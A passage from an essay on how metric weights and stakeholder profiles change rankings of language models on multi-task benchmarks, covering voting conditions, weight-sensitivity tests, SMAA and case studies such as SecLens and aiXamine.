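In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treated a benchmark's tasks as the voters and measured how unstable real rankings are. Their measure of diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings have nothing in common. To measure instability, they searched for the irrelevant change that would disturb the overall ranking most.

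For seven benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This should keep the models in the same order on that task but bring their scores closer together, which has the same effect on the average as lowering the task's weight. Their measure therefore shows how far an unfavourable choice of weights could reorder the models. The weights could differ by a factor of 100 or more, far more than stakeholders disagreed in any of the surveys described so far.

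On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks have a diversity of 0.82, the search reversed the order of 54% of pairs among the top 100 models and moved one model by about 85 places. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks with a diversity of 0.13, it reversed 12% of pairs. Diversity correlated with the share of reversed pairs at 0.96. The plots include artificial benchmarks with identical tasks and with random tasks, which probably raise the correlation.

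Zhang and Hardt added weaker models to eleven benchmarks that use win rates and tracked the order of the top 20%. In more than half of the benchmarks, a top model moved across at least half of the places in that group. The correlation with diversity was lower here, at 0.61.

Some trade-off between diverse tasks and a stable ranking is inevitable, because weights can change the ranking only when tasks rank the models differently. A stable ranking may mean only that the tasks all measure much the same thing.

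### When majority voting works

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics may produce only some of those combinations. *Beyond Arrow* identifies three conditions under which majority voting gives a proper ranking and meets Arrow's other requirements.

- *Single-peaked rankings.* The evaluator can line up the models so that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. The opening example passes with the line A, B, C: accuracy is highest at A, safety at B and speed at C.
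- *Group-separable rankings.* Any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each metric puts one whole group above the other. Different metrics can favour different groups.
- *Distance-restricted rankings.* Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The guarantees for single-peaked and group-separable rankings also need an odd number of metrics.

*Beyond Arrow* tests these conditions on HELM's MMLU results, with 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of metrics. In 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations, at least one condition holds in all 57 subjects. But four of the six metrics are slightly different ways of checking whether the answer is correct. The rankings are single-peaked in every subject in 99% of cases when the set contains only accuracy metrics, compared with 33% when it includes time or length.

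The next table shows how often individual subjects pass when there are three metrics, in per cent.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Majority gives a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39 | 99.94 |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79 | 80.84 |

The 99.94% is less impressive than it looks because two accuracy metrics that nearly always agree will outvote the efficiency metric, so the result is roughly the accuracy ranking. The condition therefore holds most often where metrics overlap and an evaluator least needs weights. It also holds less often as the number of models grows. With three metrics, 93% of the rankings are single-peaked for sets of three models but only 23% for the set of nine, and public leaderboards often have dozens of models.

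Majority voting can give a useful answer even when the conditions fail, because they are sufficient but not necessary. On OpenML, a collection of datasets for testing conventional machine-learning methods, only 4 of 80 datasets meet any of the conditions when the metrics are accuracy, training time and prediction time. Majority voting still gives a full ranking on 40 datasets. On another 21, one method beats all the others, which is enough for someone who only needs to choose one model.

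Stakeholder weights fit into this scheme as extra votes. Weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 become 12, 5 and 3 copies of the corresponding metrics' rankings. Repeating votes preserves single-peakedness and group separability, so majority voting can still give a proper ranking. But accuracy has 12 of the 20 votes, so safety and speed matter only when two models tie on accuracy. Under a weighted sum with the same weights, a large enough lead on safety could still decide the result.

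Majority voting also ignores the size of the differences between models, which most buyers would want to know. In Formal Logic, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, although GPT-4 gets 65% of the questions right and GPT-3.5 only 40%. When no model beats all the others, *Beyond Arrow* recommends taking the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing within that group by the application's priorities. In Formal Logic, where these three models form a cycle, a buyer who cares mainly about accuracy would choose GPT-4.

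## Testing whether a ranking depends on the weights

With a weighted sum, an evaluator can calculate exactly which weights would change a ranking. The order of two models depends only on the differences between them:

A ranks above B when w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ > 0

Here d₁ to dₖ are A's leads over B on each metric, negative where A trails. In the opening example, A leads B by 15 points on accuracy and trails by 25 on safety and 10 on speed. A therefore ranks above B when 15 times the accuracy weight exceeds 25 times the safety weight plus 10 times the speed weight.

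The weights that make two models tie form a flat boundary. With three metrics, the possible sets of weights fill a triangle with one corner for each metric, and the boundary is a straight line across it. Chen and Jagadish (2026) describe in *The General Stability of Ranking* how these boundaries divide the space of weights into convex regions, each with its own ranking. Because the regions are convex, if two stakeholders' weights give the same ranking, any blend of their weights gives it too.

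If A dominates B, none of A's leads is negative, so their weighted sum can't be negative and B never ranks above A. But a model that no other model dominates may still be unable to rank first under any weights. If we add a fourth model with scores of 78, 69 and 68 to the example, none of the other three beats it on every metric, but their average scores (78.3, 70 and 68.3) are all higher. The average of their weighted totals is therefore higher than the fourth model's total whatever the weights, so at least one of them always ranks above it.

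### The smallest change that alters first place

Suppose safety and speed equally share the weight that accuracy does not have. If accuracy has a weight of a, the totals are:

- A: 55 + 35a
- B: 72.5 + 2.5a
- C: 80 − 10a

C leads until a reaches 25/45, or about 0.556, and A leads above that. B never leads as a varies, although it wins with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

A flip threshold is the smallest amount of weight that must move between metrics to change first place. To overturn a lead as cheaply as possible, the evaluator takes weight from the metric where the leader is furthest ahead of the rival and gives it to the one where the leader is furthest behind:

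weight to move = leader's margin / (leader's largest d − leader's smallest d)

The formula works as long as the metric losing weight starts with at least the amount to be moved. For the stakeholder with weights of 0.6 for accuracy, 0.25 for safety and 0.15 for speed, A leads B by 1.25 points, so the weight to move is 1.25 / (15 + 25), or 0.031. A leads C by 4 points, which gives 4 / (20 + 45), or 0.062. The flip threshold is the smaller number, 0.031. If the stakeholder had divided 100 points among the metrics, moving four points from accuracy to safety would make B the winner.

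Putting C first requires moving slightly more than 0.062 of weight, because at 0.062 B is still ahead of both A and C. The smallest change that puts C level with both moves 0.056 from accuracy and 0.009 from safety to speed. *Novel types of sensitivity analysis for additive multiple criteria decision making methods* (1995) includes a method for finding the smallest change in the weights that puts a chosen option first.

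Many evaluators try only a few alternative sets of weights. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run a live-commerce store, gives 0.7 of the weight to business results, 0.2 to reliability and 0.1 to continuity. The top four models kept their places when reliability's weight doubled to 0.4 at the expense of business results, and again when only business results counted. In the published scores, each of the four beats the next on both business results and reliability, and all score close to 1 on continuity, so these tests could not have reordered them. Further down the ranking, Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.014, and moving about 0.11 of the weight from business results to reliability reverses their order.

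### Changing one weight or dropping a metric

An evaluator who changes one weight at a time has to spread the difference over the others, and how they spread it can decide the result. In the example, B never led when safety and speed shared the remaining weight equally. If they share it in the stakeholder's own proportions, 5 to 3, and accuracy's weight varies over the same range, B leads whenever that weight is between 0.11 and 0.56.

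Dropping a metric sets its weight to zero and raises the weights of the others. Starting from equal weights, C wins when either accuracy or safety is dropped, and B wins when speed is dropped. A never wins in this test because it needs a high weight on accuracy. The test can show that a ranking relies on a metric, but not how the ranking changes when someone cares about that metric more than the evaluator does.

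*ABAQUS* (2026), an index that ranks languages by their resources for language technology, uses this test and also varies the weights at random. Dropping the model coverage dimension changed the ranking most, lowering its correlation with the default ranking to 0.892. When the researchers multiplied each of the six weights by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 in a thousand trials, the average correlation was 0.989. But these factors can change the ratio between two weights at most threefold, so the test doesn't cover the view that a default ratio is wrong by a factor of five.

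### Drawing all the weights at random

*Simulation Techniques for the Sensitivity Analysis of Multicriteria Decision-Models* (Butler et al., 1997) proposed changing all the weights at once by simulation. Evaluators often draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to 1. In its symmetric form, a single parameter, α, controls how even the weights are. With α = 1, every set of weights is equally likely. Higher values tend to produce nearly equal weights, while lower values tend to put most of the weight on a single metric.

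Treating all weightings as equally likely makes strong priorities very rare when there are many metrics, even though it sounds neutral. For a uniform draw over k metrics, the chance that a particular metric gets a weight above x is (1 − x)^(k−1). The table gives examples.

| Number of metrics | Average size of the largest weight | Chance that a particular metric gets over half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 25% |
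| 5 | 0.46 | 6% |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| 24 | 0.16 | about 1 in 8 million |

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) drew 10,000 sets of weights in this way for nine metrics of safety, security and privacy. Only about 39 of these should give privacy more than half the weight. A hospital's privacy officer might well want that much, but so few sets would hardly affect the average result.

Uniform draws can therefore understate how much stakeholders disagree. If the metrics are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the correlation between composites with weights w and v is

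correlation = Σwᵢvᵢ / √(Σwᵢ² × Σvᵢ²)

With nine metrics, a composite score whose weights are drawn uniformly at random typically has a correlation of about 0.75 with the equally weighted score. Two specialists who each give 0.6 to a different metric and 0.05 to each of the other eight produce composites with a correlation of only 0.20. Comparing every draw with equal weights also hides part of the disagreement, because two stakeholders can differ moderately from equal weights in opposite directions. Deniz and colleagues also ranked the models with six written stakeholder profiles, which test such differences better.

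Like a plain average, uniform draws also favour any quality that the evaluator has split into several metrics.

### Using what stakeholders have already said

Restricting the draws to weights that fit a stated order of importance can reverse the result. In the example, C comes first in 51% of all possible weightings, B in 33% and A in 15%. If a lawyer ranks accuracy first, safety second and speed third, A comes first in 52% of the weightings that fit this order, B in 40% and C in 8%. C's share falls because most of the weightings that put it first give speed a high weight, and this lawyer ranks speed last.

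Evaluators can set looser or tighter limits on the weights. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a personnel officer who thinks aptitude should count about twice as much as experience, and accepts any ratio within 20% of that. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) samples scoring functions that fit a decision-maker's stated preferences, and counts how often each option beats each of the others.

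The restriction on which weights to test has to come from the stakeholders. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026), which tests how well language models add logging statements to code, ranked the same model first under all 512 combinations of weights it tried. Every combination kept the researchers' order of importance for the metrics, so the result does not show which model would rank first for a developer who orders them differently.

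### The share of weightings behind each rank

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) reverses the usual procedure by finding the weights that would put each option first. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, designed it for groups whose members need not state any preferences. *SMAA-2* (2001) extends the analysis to every rank. A program repeatedly draws random weights, ranks the options under each draw and records their places. An option's rank acceptability index for a given rank is the share of draws in which it takes that rank. Its central weight vector is the average of the weights that put it first.

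The table shows the results for the three models, with all weightings equally likely. The figures for ranks are percentages, and the last column lists the weights for accuracy, safety and speed.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Average weights when first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.5 | 16.2 | 68.4 | 0.73, 0.15, 0.12 |
| B | 33.2 | 55.3 | 11.4 | 0.27, 0.59, 0.14 |
| C | 51.3 | 28.5 | 20.2 | 0.26, 0.22, 0.52 |

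The last column may be the most useful to a buyer, who can look for the row closest to their own priorities. B is also a reasonable compromise for a group that cannot agree, since it comes last in only 11% of weightings.

C's 51% depends on the distribution of weights the evaluator chose, and it is not the probability that C is the right choice. Even a uniform distribution can be defined in more than one way. In a hiring example from Chen and Jagadish, one ranking of three candidates holds when the weight for aptitude is between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half of the possible range. Chen and Jagadish instead measure shares by the angle of the weight vector, which gives the same ranking 59%.

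The share of possible weights that produce a complete ranking is also hard to interpret when the list is long. Asudeh and colleagues studied an index of computer science departments that combines two citation measures using a single weight. Varying that weight produced 336 different rankings of the top 100. A weight of 0.3 gave a ranking that put Cornell 11th and had a share of only 0.3%. The ranking with the largest share, about 2%, put Cornell 10th. Even the most stable ranking therefore looks fragile, though many of the rankings produced by nearby weights may differ from it only by a swap far down the list.

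Chen and Jagadish handle this by giving similar rankings partial credit of e^(−distance), where the user defines the distance. A buyer might count only changes in first place. Asudeh and colleagues argue that a stable ranking is more likely to be meaningful. Chen and Jagadish treat stability as a property to measure, not as a reason to prefer a ranking, and I think they are right to be more careful.

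 A buyer with unusual priorities is not wrong because few other weightings give the same winner.

### Resampling the people who answered

When the weights come from a survey, the evaluator can test whether enough people took part. For WebCoderBench, the evaluator would draw 141 answers at random from the survey's 141, allowing repeats, and recalculate the weights and the ranking. They would repeat this at least a thousand times. GPT-5-High would probably keep its lead, because overturning it takes a shift of 2.6 points of weight, and chance typically moves a pooled weight by only about 0.6 points.

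This test concerns the average respondent, so it cannot detect a split between two camps. To detect one, the evaluator has to rank the models using each respondent's own weights and count how often each model comes first.

Resampling also works badly for tiny groups. With two designers, half of the resamples reproduce the original average and the other half count one designer twice.

### When the weights hardly matter

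Weights matter much less when the metrics are positively correlated. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, cites Wilks's 1938 theorem that, with enough positively correlated variables, almost any two weightings give nearly the same result. Higher values must be better on every metric, so an evaluator has to reverse the scales for cost and delay first.

The reason is visible in the formula for two composites. If the metrics have the same spread and every pair has a correlation of r, it becomes

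correlation = (r + (1 − r)Σwᵢvᵢ) / √((r + (1 − r)Σwᵢ²) × (r + (1 − r)Σvᵢ²))

The weights affect only the terms with (1 − r), which shrink as r rises. For the two specialists with nine metrics, the correlation between their composites is 0.20 when r is 0, 0.78 when r is 0.5 and 0.97 when r is 0.9. Adding metrics usually raises the correlation too, because spreading the weights more thinly makes the sums in those terms smaller.

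*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which judges predicted 90 psychology students' grades from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. Formulas with weights inferred from the judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the actual grades. Formulas with random weights averaged 0.51, as long as each measure counted in the right direction. A formula with equal weights reached 0.60.

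Those studies had an outcome to predict, so one set of weights could be more accurate than another. Stakeholder weights express what people want, and no later result shows that the lawyer's weights were less accurate than the developer's. The finding that equal weights predict better therefore doesn't apply here, but the argument about correlations does, because it concerns how similar two composites are.

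McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, objects that the metrics in real choices usually conflict. A buyer can ignore every dominated option, and among the rest, a gain on one metric comes with a loss on another. With only two metrics, the order of the remaining options on one is the exact reverse of their order on the other. McClelland argues that the correlation between the metrics' values is then typically between −0.7 and −1. At a correlation of −0.93, equal weights would explain only about 12% of the variance in the scores of someone whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

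A list that includes weak models can hide this conflict. Suppose five models have these scores for accuracy and safety: 40 and 40, 50 and 50, 60 and 60, 90 and 70, 70 and 90. The correlation between the two metrics is 0.73. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give almost the same ranking as weights of 0.25 and 0.75, with a Spearman correlation of 0.9. But the last two models beat the other three on both metrics, and which of them ranks first depends entirely on which metric has more weight. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes from Wilks's theorem that the rank order stays almost constant. Even when it does, a change in weights can change which model ranks first, and therefore which one a buyer chooses.

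Dawes and McClelland draw opposite lessons from the Denver police department's choice of handgun ammunition in the 1970s. Officials could not agree on how to weight stopping an attacker against avoiding injury. Dawes reports that equal weights led to a bullet that was better on both counts than the one in use. McClelland points out that only three of the 80 bullets could come first under any weighted sum. One ranks first when stopping effectiveness has a weight below 0.33, another between 0.33 and 0.54, and the third above 0.54. For someone with a true weight of 0.7, equal weights would lead to a bullet with only 65% of the best available value. The two accounts are compatible because almost any sensible weights would have improved on the old bullet, but the choice among the three depended on the weights.

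McClelland does not conclude that the weights must be precise. In a study of 24 cars with 11 attributes, the best car scored 68 points under the Automobile Club of Southern California's own weights. The car ranked first with equal weights scored 59 on the same scale. With weights based only on the club's order of importance, the best car ranked first. This supports asking stakeholders to at least rank the metrics, even when they cannot give reliable numbers.

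Models with similar scores can also change order even when the overall correlation is high. In *ABAQUS*, the equal-weight ranking had a correlation of 0.959 with the default ranking across 4,559 languages, but only 0.220 within the most sensitive band of scores. The totals in that band were so close that small changes reordered most of the languages.

### Errors in the metrics

All these tests treat the metrics as exact, but a model's accuracy would change somewhat with a different set of questions. If the errors on different metrics are independent, the standard error of one model's lead over another is

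standard error of lead = √(w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + … + wₖ²sₖ²)

where s₁ to sₖ are the standard errors of the differences on each metric. Suppose the accuracy scores in the example come from 500 questions and the safety scores from 200 prompts, with separate questions for each model and no error in speed. The difference between A and B then has a standard error of 2.4 points on accuracy and 4.3 on safety. With weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the standard error of A's lead is 1.8 points. The lead itself is only 1.25, so another set of questions could easily put B first with the same weights.

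Ten times as many questions would cut the standard error to about 0.6 and make the lead fairly secure. But moving 0.031 of weight from accuracy to safety would still reverse it, so more testing would not settle a disagreement about priorities. A larger survey of stakeholders would not reduce the error from using too few test questions.

The weights affect how much each benchmark's sampling error matters to the ranking. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) notes that when a leaderboard weights several benchmarks equally, the smallest benchmark largely determines the sampling error of the average. A stakeholder who gives most of the weight to a safety test with 200 prompts gets a noisier ranking than one who relies on an accuracy test with thousands of questions.

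An evaluator can separate the two problems by resampling the questions with the weights fixed, then varying the weights with the scores fixed. SMAA-2 can also handle both together. It draws the scores from probability distributions and calculates a confidence factor, which is the chance that a model comes first under the average of the weights that favour it. A low value means the measurements are too imprecise to show that the model is best even for the stakeholders it suits.

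*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far language models adjust their style to a prompt, found that the order of its top three models depended on the weights. The error ranges of the three models' scores also overlapped heavily, so even a reader who accepted the published weights would have little reason to prefer the top-ranked model to the other two.

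## How far rankings move between stakeholder profiles

In WebCoderBench, the weights from six of the seven surveyed roles produced nearly the same ranking. Other evaluators have written the stakeholder profiles themselves or varied the weights another way, and the effect on their rankings ranges from a single swapped pair to a near reversal. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones they tested, but the scores still show what makes a ranking change.

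### Security officers and engineering heads

Halder and colleagues took 203 samples of vulnerable code from 93 open-source projects and paired each with the same code after the official fix, giving 406 tasks. Twelve models judged whether the code in each task was vulnerable. The researchers calculated 35 metrics of detection, reasoning, cost, speed and reliability from the results.

They then wrote five stakeholder profiles. Each profile divides 80 points among 12 to 16 of the metrics and gives the rest, more than half, a weight of zero. The weights come from job descriptions, industry frameworks and practitioners' judgement, not from a survey.

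The table compares the profiles when models got the code directly in the prompt. The shared weight is the sum, across metrics, of the smaller of the two profiles' weights, so identical profiles share 100%. The last column is the Spearman correlation between each profile's ranking and the security officer's.

| Profile | Average score | First place | Weight shared with security officer (%) | Correlation |
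|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officer | 60.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 1 |
| Security researcher | 61.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 0.99 |
| Autonomous agent | 83.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | 35 | 0.97 |
| Chief AI officer | 67.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 0.66 |
| Head of engineering | 71.8 | Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 25 | −0.67 |

The engineering head's ranking is the only one negatively correlated with the security officer's. Between the two, Gemini 3 Flash falls from first place to tenth, GPT-5.4 rises from eleventh to second, and Qwen3-Coder rises from last to third. The two rankings are also negatively correlated (−0.58 across 11 models) when models search the whole code repository with tools.

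Halder and colleagues explain the reversal by how cautious the models are. A cautious model has high precision, meaning that most of the code it flags really is vulnerable, but low recall, because it misses many flaws. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 flagged only 4 of the 62 samples concerning injection attacks and was right about 3 of them, a precision of 0.75, but missed 28 of the 31 flaws. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far less cautious on input validation. It flagged 54 of 58 samples and caught 28 of the 29 flaws, but nearly half of its alarms were false.

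The security officer's profile gives 26 points to three overlapping measures of recall and 6 to precision. It also gives 6 points to a model's score on its weakest category of flaw. This lowers Claude Opus 4.6's total because the model missed every authentication flaw. The engineering head's profile gives 12 points to precision and 5 to recall.

Recall explains the security officer's ranking well, but precision explains little of the engineering head's. That profile also gives a weight of 19 points to cost per task, time per task and throughput. If tasks ran one after another, these three metrics contribute 24 points to GPT-5.4's score of 76.7, but less than 16 to Gemini 3 Flash's 66.2. Across the eight models with cost data, they contribute between 12 and 24 points, while all the other metrics contribute between 50 and 53. Cautious models gain from higher precision and fewer false alarms,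 but they lose about as much from low recall. The engineering head's ranking of these eight models is therefore mostly a ranking by speed.

A program that labels every sample vulnerable, instantly and at no cost, would do very well under both profiles. Its recall would be perfect and its precision would be 0.5, because half of the samples are vulnerable. By the published formulas, it would score about 82 for the engineering head, ahead of all 12 models. It would score about 72 for the security officer, behind only Gemini 3 Flash, even if it never named the type of flaw or gave any evidence.

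Claude Haiku 4.5 benefits from the same weakness. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is only about 0.04, where guessing would give 0, yet it ranks fifth or better under all five profiles. A company whose departments disagree could therefore choose it as a compromise and get a model that is of little use for telling vulnerable code from fixed code.

### A gap in scores is not a change in rank

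The main result of SecLens, by Halder and colleagues, is that a model's highest and lowest profile scores can differ by up to 31 points. But the average model scores 23 points higher under the autonomous-agent profile than under the security officer's, mainly because nearly all the models follow the required format and finish their tasks without errors.

Qwen3-Coder has the largest score gap, between those same two profiles, yet it comes last under both. Gemini 3 Flash's scores for the security officer and the engineering head differ by only 7 points, but it falls nine places between the two rankings. The letter grades have the same problem because a score of 75 earns an A under every profile. All 12 models get an A under the autonomous agent profile, but none does under the security officer's.

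Subtracting each profile's average gives a fairer comparison. Qwen3-Coder is then 15 points below average for the security officer and 4.5 above average for the engineering head, so it suits the engineering head better.

The published gap for Qwen3-Coder also doesn't match its formula. The model's highest score is 77.9 and its lowest is 45.2, so the gap should be 32.7, not 31.1. The published figure is the difference between the engineering head's score and the security officer's, which Halder and colleagues also give as an example in their abstract.

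Another difficulty is that four models, which the researchers accessed through an outside service, have no cost figures. Halder and colleagues report that they left out the cost metrics for these models and divided by the remaining weight. For the chief AI officer, this would leave 52 weight points instead of 65. The four models would also not be scored on quality per dollar, a metric on which the other eight all score almost zero.

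Judging by the published scores, the scoring program probably treated the four models as free instead. Kimi K2.5, one of the four, performs much like Gemini 3 Flash under most of the other profiles. Without the cost metrics, it should have scored about 75 for the chief AI officer. Its published score is 67.8, close to what the formula gives with a cost of zero dollars. In the engineering head's ranking, Qwen3-Coder-Plus, another of the four, leads GPT-5.4 by 0.2 points, and a cost of zero would account for most of that lead.

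### Hospitals, chatbots and code assistants

Deniz and colleagues tested 121 models on nine metrics of safety, security and privacy. They wrote five stakeholder profiles for different uses, drawing on regulatory and operational guidelines, and added equal weights as a sixth. They then took the 15 models with the highest equally weighted scores and ranked them under each profile.

The last column of the table is Kendall's tau between each profile's ranking and the equally weighted one, calculated from the published ranks. Some of the paper's labels refer to smaller versions of the models than the researchers tested, so the table gives the tested versions.

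| Profile | Main priorities | First place | GPT-4o's rank | Tau with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | GPT-5 mini | 7 | 1 |
| Healthcare | Avoiding false statements, privacy, safety | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Code assistant | Secure code, resistance to attacks and jailbreaks | GPT-5 mini | 14 | 0.49 |
| Customer chatbot | Fairness, few needless refusals, coping with unusual input | Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.70 |
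| Content moderator | Safety, jailbreak resistance, few needless refusals | GPT-5 mini | 12 | 0.64 |
| Research | Privacy, fairness, factual accuracy | GPT-4o | 1 | 0.47 |

Four different models rank first across the six stakeholder profiles. The paper's main text describes this as a change of first place in four profiles, but according to the ranks in the appendix, first place differs from the equally weighted ranking in only three.

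The average tau over all pairs of profiles is 0.455, so on average 27% of the pairs of models change order between two profiles. The code assistant and research profiles disagree most. They order 53 of the 105 pairs of models differently, about as many as expected for two unrelated rankings.

GPT-4o moves 13 places between these two profiles. It has the best privacy score of the 15 models (91.1) but the worst score for resisting jailbreaks (51.4), prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Qwen3.5-27B scores 99.5 for jailbreak resistance but 48.4 for privacy. It comes fifth as a code assistant and last for research.

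Among the 15 models, jailbreak resistance and privacy have a correlation of −0.69. The conflict is much weaker among all 121 models, where privacy's correlations with the other eight metrics average 0.13 in absolute value. Selecting models by their average score probably strengthens the conflict, because a model that is poor at both rarely reaches the top 15, so the models that do are often good at one and poor at the other. McClelland described this kind of conflict among the best options.

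Across Deniz and colleagues' 10,000 random weightings, the average tau with the equally weighted ranking was 0.775. This isn't directly comparable with the figure of 0.455, which compares the profiles with each other rather than with equal weights. The 0.775 also covers all the models, including weak ones that stay near the bottom under almost any weights.

The second difference matters even within the top 15. Rankings from the five written profiles have an average tau of 0.57 with the equal-weight ranking but only about 0.40 with each other.

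Four models accounted for 82% of the first places in the random draws, and eight models in all ranked first at least once. Deniz and colleagues conclude that the broad tiers are stable but the order within the top tier depends on the weights. The evidence supports this, although a hospital choosing a model cares mostly about that order.

### Rankings that hardly move

Cao and colleagues found far more stability in FinTrace, their test of how models use financial data tools. They dropped each of the nine metrics in turn and ranked the 13 models again. The lowest tau was 0.974, which corresponds to one swapped pair. Weighting groups of metrics equally and replacing the average with the median each swapped one pair in the middle of the table. The same three models stayed on top in every test.

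The leader, Claude Opus 4.6, has the best score on six of the nine metrics, so modest changes in the weights cannot displace it. But the reweightings tested are all mild, and none gives more than 17% of the weight to whether the final answer is correct. GPT-5.4 has the best score on that metric, and it takes first place once correctness has more than about 48% of the weight, if the other eight metrics share the rest equally. An analyst who mainly needs the right figure might well give correctness that much weight.

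Replacing the language model that judges six of the metrics had a slightly larger effect than any of these tests. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, two pairs swapped places, including second and third.

Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026), in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, report similar stability. They tested how well 14 models plan the steps needed to answer business questions about customer calls, such as which database to search first. They measured the plans with seven metrics. They had successive revisions of each plan, and they chose weights that give the later, better versions higher scores.

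They compared the rankings from these weights with those from equal weights. The Spearman correlation was 0.934 when the prompt included examples of plans being revised, and 0.894 when it did not. With ten sets of random weights, the median correlations were 0.890 and 0.842, respectively. All the random sets kept 70% of the weight on effectiveness and 30% on efficiency, so they don't cover a call centre that cares mostly about efficiency.

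Nathan and colleagues conclude that the rankings are stable, but the winner can change. Without the revision examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first with 83.3, and seven other models are within 2.3 points of it. Weighting the seven published metrics equally puts GPT-4o first with 84.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fifth with 83.8. The overall correlation stays high because the weaker models, with published scores as low as 56.8, keep their places. With the revision examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first under both sets of weights.

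The rankings also depend on the choice of judge. On a smaller set of questions, the rankings from two judges had a correlation of only 0.60.

No choice of weights could change the winner in *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), where ten models took turns writing test questions for each other and answering them, over 3,600 rounds. Each model had two main results, how well its questions exposed the other models' mistakes and how accurately it answered, and GPT-5.5 came first on both.

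The order further down depends on the weights. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks sixth for answering but last for writing questions, because the judges rejected 30% of its questions as unsound. GPT-5.2 ranks ninth for answering and seventh for writing questions. Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore the better choice of the two for solving problems, and GPT-5.2 for testing other models. Chen and colleagues also found that changing the weights reordered some neighbouring models but left the broad structure of the ranking intact.

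### Why some rankings move and others do not

Switching stakeholder profiles changes the ranking when some models do better on one metric but worse on another, the profiles weight those metrics differently enough, and the models' overall scores are close enough for the change in weights to reverse their order.

SecLens shows the effect of conflict most clearly. The chief AI officer and the engineering head each share only 25% of their weight with the security officer, but the chief AI officer's ranking has a correlation of 0.66 with the security officer's, while the engineering head's has a correlation of −0.67. The amount of shared weight therefore cannot explain the reversal, which depends on where the rest of the weight goes. The engineering head puts much of it on speed, and the two slowest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, are among the best at finding flaws.

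A large difference in weights can have little effect on the ranking when there is no such conflict. The autonomous-agent profile puts 58% of its weight on reliability metrics, which have little weight in the security officer's profile. But the models barely differ in reliability, so their order depends mostly on how well they detect flaws, and the ranking is almost the same as the security officer's.

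The profiles in SecLens are also far more extreme than the surveyed ones in WebCoderBench. Apart from the two designers, any two roles in the WebCoderBench survey share at least 89% of their weight. The difference probably comes partly from how the researchers obtained the weights. Averaging the rankings of 20 or 30 people brings a role's weights closer together, while someone writing a profile can leave out most of the metrics and make each role distinctive. A survey of real security officers and engineering heads might produce less extreme weights than SecLens uses.

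How far rankings move also depends on how close the scores are. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested how well 37 models imitate people answering surveys, by giving them the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and having them fill in a questionnaire about work. The score combines five comparisons with the real answers. The spread of answers and the correlations between questions each have a weight of 0.25. The consistency of the answers and the links between attitudes, engagement and performance each have a weight of 0.20, and differences between demographic groups have a weight of 0.10.

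Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed these weights before they ran any model, so they could not choose weights to suit the results, but this does not make the ranking less sensitive to the weights. The best language model scored 0.81, and a statistical method that uses no language model scored 0.82. If each were ahead by 0.1 on one of the five comparisons, moving 0.05 of the weight from the comparison the statistical method wins to the one the language model wins would cancel the 0.01 lead. The real answers of the same employees scored 0.89. With differences of the same size, cancelling their lead over the best language model would take a shift of 0.4.

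## Whether elicited weights measure stakeholders' priorities

Written profiles moved the rankings more than surveyed weights did. A buyer should choose between them based on whether a survey captures what lawyers, developers or security officers want from a model.

A lawyer's weights can't be checked against a correct answer, but good weights should pass four tests. The lawyer should give similar weights a month later, and a second method of eliciting them should give similar results. The lawyer should understand what each metric measures. After working with several models, the lawyer should tend to prefer the ones that score higher under those weights. Giving similar weights a month later proves little on its own, because someone who rates every metric as essential will produce the same weights every time.

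Studies that weight language model metrics have made few of these checks. WebCoderBench surveyed each respondent once, using one method. Albrecht and Reitmann, like Han and colleagues, checked whether respondents' pairwise comparisons were consistent with each other, which doesn't establish that they reflect the respondents' priorities. Much of the evidence therefore comes from older experiments in decision research and newer studies of people rating chatbots' answers.

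### Too little attention to the range

In the earlier swing-weighting example, a respondent gave 100 points to a 20-point gap in accuracy and 20 points to a 2-point gap in safety. A new model then widened the safety gap to 17 points. If every point of safety is worth the same, the respondent should now give the safety gap 170 points, and its weight should rise from 0.17 to 0.63.

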